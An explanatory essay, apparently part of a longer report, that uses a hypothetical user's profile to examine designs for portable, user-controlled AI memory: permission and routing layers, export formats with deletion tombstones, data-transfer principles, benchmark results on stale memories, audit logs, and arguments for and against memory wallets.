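If Hanna's profile stays where it is until she chooses what to move, software has to show her the entries, hold back the ones she skips, and stop each company from taking more than she agreed to. Developers have already built systems that do parts of this. Those systems are good evidence that the parts are technically possible, but much weaker evidence that companies will adopt them or that people like Hanna will use them. Most of the systems seem to have few users so far.

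### The Human Context Protocol

The fullest design for a shared store is the Human Context Protocol (HCP), which Shah and colleagues proposed. *The Future of Personal AI* divides such a store into five parts:

- The memory store holds readable entries, each with a date, a source, a category and a confidence level.
- The permission service checks which assistant is making a request and which categories the user has opened to it, either temporarily or until further notice.
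- The router picks out the entries that the task needs and strips unrelated details from them.
- The access log lists every reading and every change. The system can add lines to the log but can't alter old ones.
- The interface gives assistants the tools to search, add, update and delete entries.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Human Context Protocol* describes a server whose interface has three tools. One returns a description of how the store organises preferences, one searches the preferences, and one updates them.

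Suppose Hanna keeps her five entries in such a store. She lets the assistant at work read two categories, food and communication style, and asks it to book Friday's team lunch and email everyone the details. The assistant looks up the store's categories and searches for preferences about a team lunch. The permission service checks the assistant's access token, a code that shows what it may read, and excludes three entries. The router then selects which of the other two to send.

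| Entry | Category | Permission service | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian | Food | Allows it | Sends "vegetarian", without the chat it came from |
| Likes short answers | Communication style | Allows it | Holds it back, as the email is for colleagues |
| Anxious about money | Money | Blocks it | – |
| Plans to resign in March; nobody at work knows | Confidential | Blocks it | – |
| Puts family before career | Values | Blocks it | – |

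The assistant receives one word, and the log records the time and the entry it read. If the assistant notices that the team likes a Thai restaurant near the depot, it can submit that as a new entry. The store records the entry with its source so that Hanna can inspect it.

The order of these checks matters because a system that retrieves entries only by similarity would rank the resignation highly for a spring staffing plan. The permission service removes it before the router considers relevance. This works only if the entry has the right category. In an essay published by the technology publisher O'Reilly, a developer who spent a year building a personal store suggests that an agent on a work account should see work and public information but nothing about family. That rule would keep information about Hanna's children out of the staffing plan, but not her resignation, which is about work.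 The category therefore has to show who may know something as well as what it is about. *The Future of Personal AI* leaves open whether permissions should attach to a subject, a purpose, a role or a single session.

The router is also a privacy risk because it has to read every permitted entry to choose among them. Most memory systems do this with a language model on a company's server, so one more company sees the profile. The report recommends running a small model on the user's own device and calling a larger one only with explicit permission.

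Shah and colleagues have a working prototype, which suggests that the basic idea is workable, but the Stanford lab still describes a reference version of the server as something it aims to create. The prototype does not settle how often a router would send too much, and *The Future of Personal AI* calls for benchmarks to measure this.

### Portable Memory

HCP keeps the profile in one place, where assistants can access it. Portable Memory, which Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues at the software company MacPaw proposed in July 2026, packages the profile so that it can be moved. It defines a folder of plain-text files in which each line is one record. The folder also contains a history of changes, a list of deletions, and a checksum for each file, a short code that reveals any later alteration. It leaves out the vectors, since the new system can compute its own.

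If the receiving system doesn't recognise a field, it must keep the field and pass it on unchanged. This rule would have preserved the note that nobody at work knows about March, which disappeared from Hanna's pasted list. But a system can preserve a field without acting on it. An assistant that didn't recognise a field called "confidential" could store it unchanged and still mention the resignation to her boss.

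Products can meet the standard at four levels. At L0 a product exports a valid folder, and at L1 it also imports one without losing or duplicating anything. L2 requires deletions to reach everything derived from the deleted record. L3 adds signed deletion records and a package of evidence for auditors. MacPaw plans to certify only products that reach L2 or higher.

Suppose Hanna deletes the Rotterdam email from a product at L2. The product writes a *tombstone*, a record of what she deleted, when and why. The tombstone also lists everything else the product removed with the email, such as the entry "puts family before career" and its vector. If she later imports an old backup, the importing system reads the tombstones first and skips the email. MacPaw tests this by importing an out-of-date folder that still contains deleted records and checking that they stay deleted. A new provider can also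 learn from the stated reason whether the entry was false or Hanna was just leaving.

The test covers only the copies that a system knows about. A tombstone has no effect on a file on Hanna's laptop or at a company that never imports the tombstone. The published example has fields for facts, text fragments and vectors but none for tuned weights. A signature proves who issued a tombstone but not that the company carried out the deletion, so someone would still have to search the system for traces of the email afterwards.

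Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues acknowledge that the format has had little use. It has two implementations, both by MacPaw, and is used in one product, MacPaw's own memory system. The two implementations produce identical files from the same data, which can be difficult because programs often write the same number differently, for example as 1 or 1.0. The format has no method yet for giving an assistant only part of a profile. That is HCP's main purpose, so the two designs could complement each other. At least two other groups have proposed their own formats. MacPaw's researchers see this as a sign of demand, but it could also leave users with several standards that don't work together.

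### Filtering the data and vetting the recipient

Unlike both of those designs, Selective Memory, the tool from the Center for Democracy and Technology, does not need companies to cooperate. It runs entirely on the user's own computer and flags sensitive conversations in an exported ChatGPT or Claude archive. The user then decides which conversations to keep and what to black out, and saves a clean file for the new service.

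The tool's keyword rules should catch Hanna's questions about mortgage rates, but they could easily miss her resignation if she wrote only that she "won't be here for the summer rota". Tech and Social Cohesion reports that the center calls the tool "a demonstration to prompt action from prominent AI companies". That description is fair, since a company that can run a chatbot can also build a filter into its export page.

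Filtering protects Hanna only if the file reaches a company she can trust. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* proposes five principles:

1. Users can download their personal data and request direct transfers, in a documented, machine-readable format.
2. Portability covers personal data, including data a service uses to customise its behaviour, but not training data or model weights.
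3. Transfer tools follow an open specification, and companies that take data in also let it out.
4. AI services use open protocols and don't impose unduly restrictive terms on access.
5. In a direct transfer, each company vets the other's privacy, security and identity checks.

The second principle might cover the entry "anxious about money", because the assistant uses it to adapt its replies. The organisation may not have intended this, since its 2024 essay left out derived data.

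The fifth principle requires many checks if companies follow it separately. With 20 services, each would have to vet the 19 others, for a total of 380 checks. The Data Transfer Initiative's Data Trust Registry applies shared criteria, so each service can be checked once and the others can rely on the result, which reduces the total to 20. Companies already use the registry, including the German startup Helmit, which has its highest trust level.

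The registry solves a problem, but it vets the company, not how the company uses each entry. A lender with excellent security could pass and still use Hanna's money worries to time its offers. A trustworthy company can also be sold along with its customers' data, as 23andMe was after it went bankrupt in 2025.

### Reading

Scoped access requires someone to define the scope, and with OAuth each service defines its own permissions, so software can't apply the same limit everywhere. The Data Transfer Initiative gives the example of a traveller who wants a booking agent to spend no more than $1,500 and has to set that limit by hand on each site. Engineers are working on extensions that would express such limits in a standard form. For Hanna, a request might read "food preferences only, until Friday".

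People also make mistakes when they set permissions. In a user study for *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), participants chose the data an agent would need for a task. Those whose choices matched the agent's made the right decision 88.9% of the time about sharing but only 62.5% about not sharing. At the second rate, someone with eight entries to hold back would release three. Preferences also varied within a single area. Participants would let an agent use a passport scan for travel but didn't want it to fetch and share the scan automatically. A single permission for "travel" or "work" is therefore too broad for some of what it covers.

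Even a perfect permission system cannot control what a recipient has already saved. Suppose Hanna lets a budgeting assistant read "plans to resign in March" for one afternoon, and it saves a note that her income will drop in the spring. When she withdraws access that evening, the store refuses the assistant's next request, but the note remains. Xu and colleagues tested withdrawals of consent in their *MemShift* benchmark, and every memory system they measured that stored derived items still leaked information after the withdrawal.

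*The Future of Personal AI* says that trust in such a store must not depend on voluntary compliance by the companies that read from it. Once text has left the store, however, trust does depend on voluntary compliance, unless the law or a contract binds the company. ProjectVRM's *Protocols for MyTerms* (2025) describes how a person could attach their own contract terms to a disclosure, including one made through HCP. A term such as "delete after this task" would give Hanna grounds to complain if the company broke it, but she would still have to find out that it had.

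The safest remedy is to send less. The budgeting assistant could work with a monthly income figure for April and no reason for the change. It might guess the reason, but it would not have the user's own statement of it.

### Editing

The developer in the O'Reilly essay separates the rights to read, propose, change and delete an entry. An agent's observation should normally enter the store as a proposal, which the user can accept, revise or reject, and an agent should have to earn the right to write directly. According to me.md's documentation, for example, an assistant connected to the UseMyContext service can only file a suggestion, which the user then approves on the service's website.

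Proposals would have let Hanna reject "puts family before career" on the day her assistant wrote it. But reviewing them takes work, so a sensible policy might accept small habits automatically, as with a transfer, and leave only the riskier entries for her to review.

Providers also need some power to edit. Only the provider is likely to notice that one lender has planted the same entry in thousands of profiles, and it should be able to remove the entry without waiting for each user to do so. But a provider could also use this power to distort profiles without users knowing, so it should log each correction, tell the user, and notify any company that received the old entry.

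#### Noticing an error and fixing it

An entry can also go wrong because the world changes. *MemShift* separates two steps that a memory must then get right. It has to notice that an item may be out of date, and it has to work out the correct new value. Xu and colleagues relate the two with a simple equation:

accuracy on changed items = (1 − m)r + ma

Here, m is the share of changes the memory misses, r is the share of recalculated items it gets right, and a is the share it gets right among the items it missed. The value of a can be above zero because later records sometimes lead the memory to the right answer anyway.

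If a memory detects 80% of changes, repairs 90% of those correctly, and is correct on 10% of the changes it misses, its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. If it repaired only 10% of the detected changes correctly, its accuracy would be 10% however many it detected.

Something close to that happened when Xu and colleagues changed people's personal definitions, such as who counts as an important contact. These are the shares of affected items that a memory built on the small model Qwen3.5-9B got right:

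| How the memory finds the new value | No tracking of changes | Tracking of changes |
|---|---|---|
| The model works it out | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| A program calculates it exactly | 61.8% | About 100% |

Tracking did not help a model that couldn't work out the answer. Exact calculation is an upper limit because it applied the same rules the researchers used to mark the results. A more realistic option was to have Qwen write its own short programs. When the underlying records changed, these programs raised accuracy on the affected items by 57 percentage points, compared with 83 for exact calculation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 91.8% right without a program when it could read every relevant record, but each recalculation took up to 44,357 tokens.

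By contrast, tracking helped a great deal with deletions. After the researchers deleted source records, the memory handled 9% of changed items correctly without tracking and 58% with it.

One version of the tracking covered only the records the model had cited when it wrote an item. It caught every change of definition but missed 17% of the items affected by changes to the records, mostly because a new record had become relevant. Hanna's profile could fail in the same way. If the entry "puts family before career" cites only the Rotterdam email, deleting that email will flag the entry, but a later chat in which she explains why she really refused the job will not, even though the chat is much better evidence.

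Each definition in *MemShift* was also a precise rule that a program could apply, but there is no such rule for Hanna's values. Software can warn that the evidence for "puts family before career" has changed, but Hanna will usually have to correct the entry herself.

### Auditing

Users can do some auditing themselves if the product shows them what it reads. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, found that an early version of Claude's memory used two visible tools, one for searching past conversations and one for listing recent chats, so users could see each time Claude looked something up. When a memory system instead adds a summary to every prompt, there is no separate lookup to show them.

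An access log shows what left the store but not what reached the model, because the software in between may shorten the text or add to it. Ferro and Schrock (2026), in the experimental draft *Signed Memory Projection Records for Verifiable AI Context Delivery*, propose a signed record of the request, the rule for selecting memories, and the exact text delivered. If Hanna's assistant gave odd advice about a job offer, such a record could show whether it had received the entry "puts family before career", but not whether the entry caused the advice.

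Outside auditors can run tests that a single user can't. They can create invented customers, plant an entry in each profile, delete it, and search every part of the system for traces of it. They can also check whether a router sends a customer's resignation plan to the employer's assistant. None of this requires reading a real person's profile. Regulators can also order a company to open its systems to inspection, which matters when the company's own logs are in doubt.

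Making a profile open to inspection reduces privacy. A log line showing that a debt adviser's assistant read "anxious about money" at 11 p.m. reveals as much as the entry does, and a log that nobody can alter will keep that line after Hanna erases the entry. Provenance also reduces privacy because it shows which of her messages led to each conclusion. A log can reduce the problem by storing a code instead of the text. The code must be computed using a secret random number, because otherwise anyone could compute the codes for a few thousand likely entries and look for a match.

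### Dividing the powers

The table sets out one reasonable division, drawing on the safeguards in these designs.

| | Read | Edit | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Everything, including inferences and their sources | Correct, delete or approve any entry | The full log |
| Old provider | What its service needs; after the user leaves, only what the law makes it keep | Correct its own errors and notify recipients | A record of what it sent and where |
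| New provider | Entries the user selected, for a stated purpose | Propose entries | Its own readings and changes |
| Parent | Alerts about serious threats; more for a young child | Delete entries for a young child | Whether the safety settings are on |
| Employer | Work entries the employee has chosen to share | Company settings, such as house style | Whether the work account follows company rules |
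| Auditor | Invented profiles; real ones only with consent or legal authority | Nothing | Logs and deletion tests |

The rows for parents and employers are the hardest to justify, because both groups have legitimate reasons to look at a profile but can do harm by looking. Helmit offers a compromise for parents. With the right authorisations, it imports a child's social media data into a scanner on the family's own device and alerts the parent only if the scanner finds signs of something like grooming or severe bullying. The same method could work for a child's chats with an assistant, depending on the scanner's error rate, since a false alarm exposes a private conversation and a miss leaves the child in danger.

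Alerts are much less suitable for employers. A company might like to know that an employee with access to customer data is about to leave, and a scanner could easily find that in Hanna's profile. But scanning would give her good reason to hide things from the assistant, and her colleagues would learn to do the same. An employer can protect customer data by controlling access to it, without reading what staff have said about their plans.

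### Who should hold the profile

The developer in the O'Reilly essay tried three ways of storing their own profile. A folder of text files on a laptop was easy to read and move, but it wasn't available on a phone, and the developer's family would never have used it. A private web server made the profile available on a phone, but the developer then had to handle security for a service with one user. The third attempt, an app that stores everything in Apple's iCloud, is still a prototype. It relies on a large company for identity, storage and synchronisation, but users can leave by exporting their data to plain text files.

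So a *user-held* profile doesn't have to sit on the user's own hardware, as long as the user decides who can access it and can move all of it elsewhere. Two other projects suggest that this is technically manageable. According to DTI, Fabric's context-use tool turns exported chats and other archives into context for agents on the user's own machine. The AI Disclosures Project's *interoperable agent memory* describes a prototype that works with more than a dozen agent systems. The weakness of this model is that if Hanna grants the wrong permission or loses her password, there may be nobody to help.

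In the *provider-held* model, today's default, the company handles backups, security and repairs, so Hanna has almost nothing to do. The company also decides what she can see, and its interests may differ from hers.

Under a *fiduciary* model, a company would still hold the profile, but the law would require it to put Hanna's interests first, as a trustee must for a beneficiary. The usual fiduciary duties are loyalty, care and confidentiality. Under the duty of loyalty, the company couldn't use "anxious about money" to sell her an expensive loan, even if its privacy policy allowed it. *The Future of Personal AI* makes a similar argument about confidentiality, that conversations with AI should have protection modelled on the privilege that covers professional advice.

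Nobody has yet shown how this would work for assistants. The nearest project is Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents*, a collaboration with Consumer Reports to build agents that act in the consumer's best interests. It is research and prototyping, and Hanna could not enforce its design goal in court. An assistant with a duty of loyalty would also have to judge what is in her interests, and if it relied on "puts family before career", it could steer her away from a job she wants. If her employer paid for the assistant, its duties to her and to the employer would conflict once she mentioned resigning.

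The models can be combined. Hanna could hold the store herself, and the law could impose a duty of loyalty on any company that reads from it. That duty would cover the copies companies keep, such as the budgeting assistant's note, as well as the original entries.

### The case against memory wallets

Zep's *The Private Agent Memory Fallacy* makes a four-part argument that a user-held "wallet" of memories will fail however well engineers build it. Zep sells memory software to developers of AI agents, so it may benefit if memory stays inside those developers' products.

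Banks and AI companies have different incentives to share user data. Banks could let apps read people's transactions because the banks earned their money from loans and fees. An AI company's advantage is its knowledge of the user, and sharing that knowledge would help rivals. This fits the weak tools companies offer for exporting learned profiles, but not the import tools that Anthropic and Google have built. The Data Transfer Initiative's third principle, reciprocity, would correct the imbalance between import and export.

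Second, Zep argues that people don't want the work. By Zep's figures, 96% of iPhone users in the United States refused tracking when Apple asked them a single yes-or-no question about it. A wallet would require decisions about every memory, agent and purpose. This objection is strong against a wallet that requires repeated decisions, but weaker against a single review at the moment of transfer. Zep's proposals, such as readable summaries and one-click deletion of everything about health, would also make that review easier.

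The third problem is that the same entry can mean different things to different assistants. A shopping assistant would treat an interest in "shooting" as a hobby, but a mental health chatbot could treat it as a warning sign. Language models can read almost any format, but they can't recover context that an entry never contained. The best solution is to send the context too, which means sending more private information.

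Zep argues that nobody will accept liability when a false memory passes through several companies and causes harm. It calls the risk "likely uninsurable" but offers no evidence from insurers. Logs and provenance would at least help a court trace the memory to its source.

History supports the objection more than Zep does. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, has argued for years through the Solid project that people should keep their data in personal "pods". Doc Searls's VRM project has promoted similar ideas for decades. Neither reached a mass audience. *The Future of Personal AI* attributes this to the difficulty of hosting a pod, a shortage of compatible services, and poor support for setting permissions in ordinary language. The O'Reilly essay attributes it to a lack of demand, and predicts that AI agents will now create that demand.

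Agents do remove some of these obstacles. People no longer have to fill in a database about themselves, because an assistant can propose entries as they talk. Most popular chat applications can already connect to an outside store through MCP, so their assistants can read from a wallet without a special agreement with each company.

Getting companies to write to Hanna's store is harder. A provider benefits from reading it but gains little from adding its own conclusions, which rivals could then read. The O'Reilly essay accepts this and would let agents keep their inferences private. Hanna could end up with a well-kept store listing her as a vegetarian who likes short answers, while each assistant keeps its own explanation of why she turned down Rotterdam.
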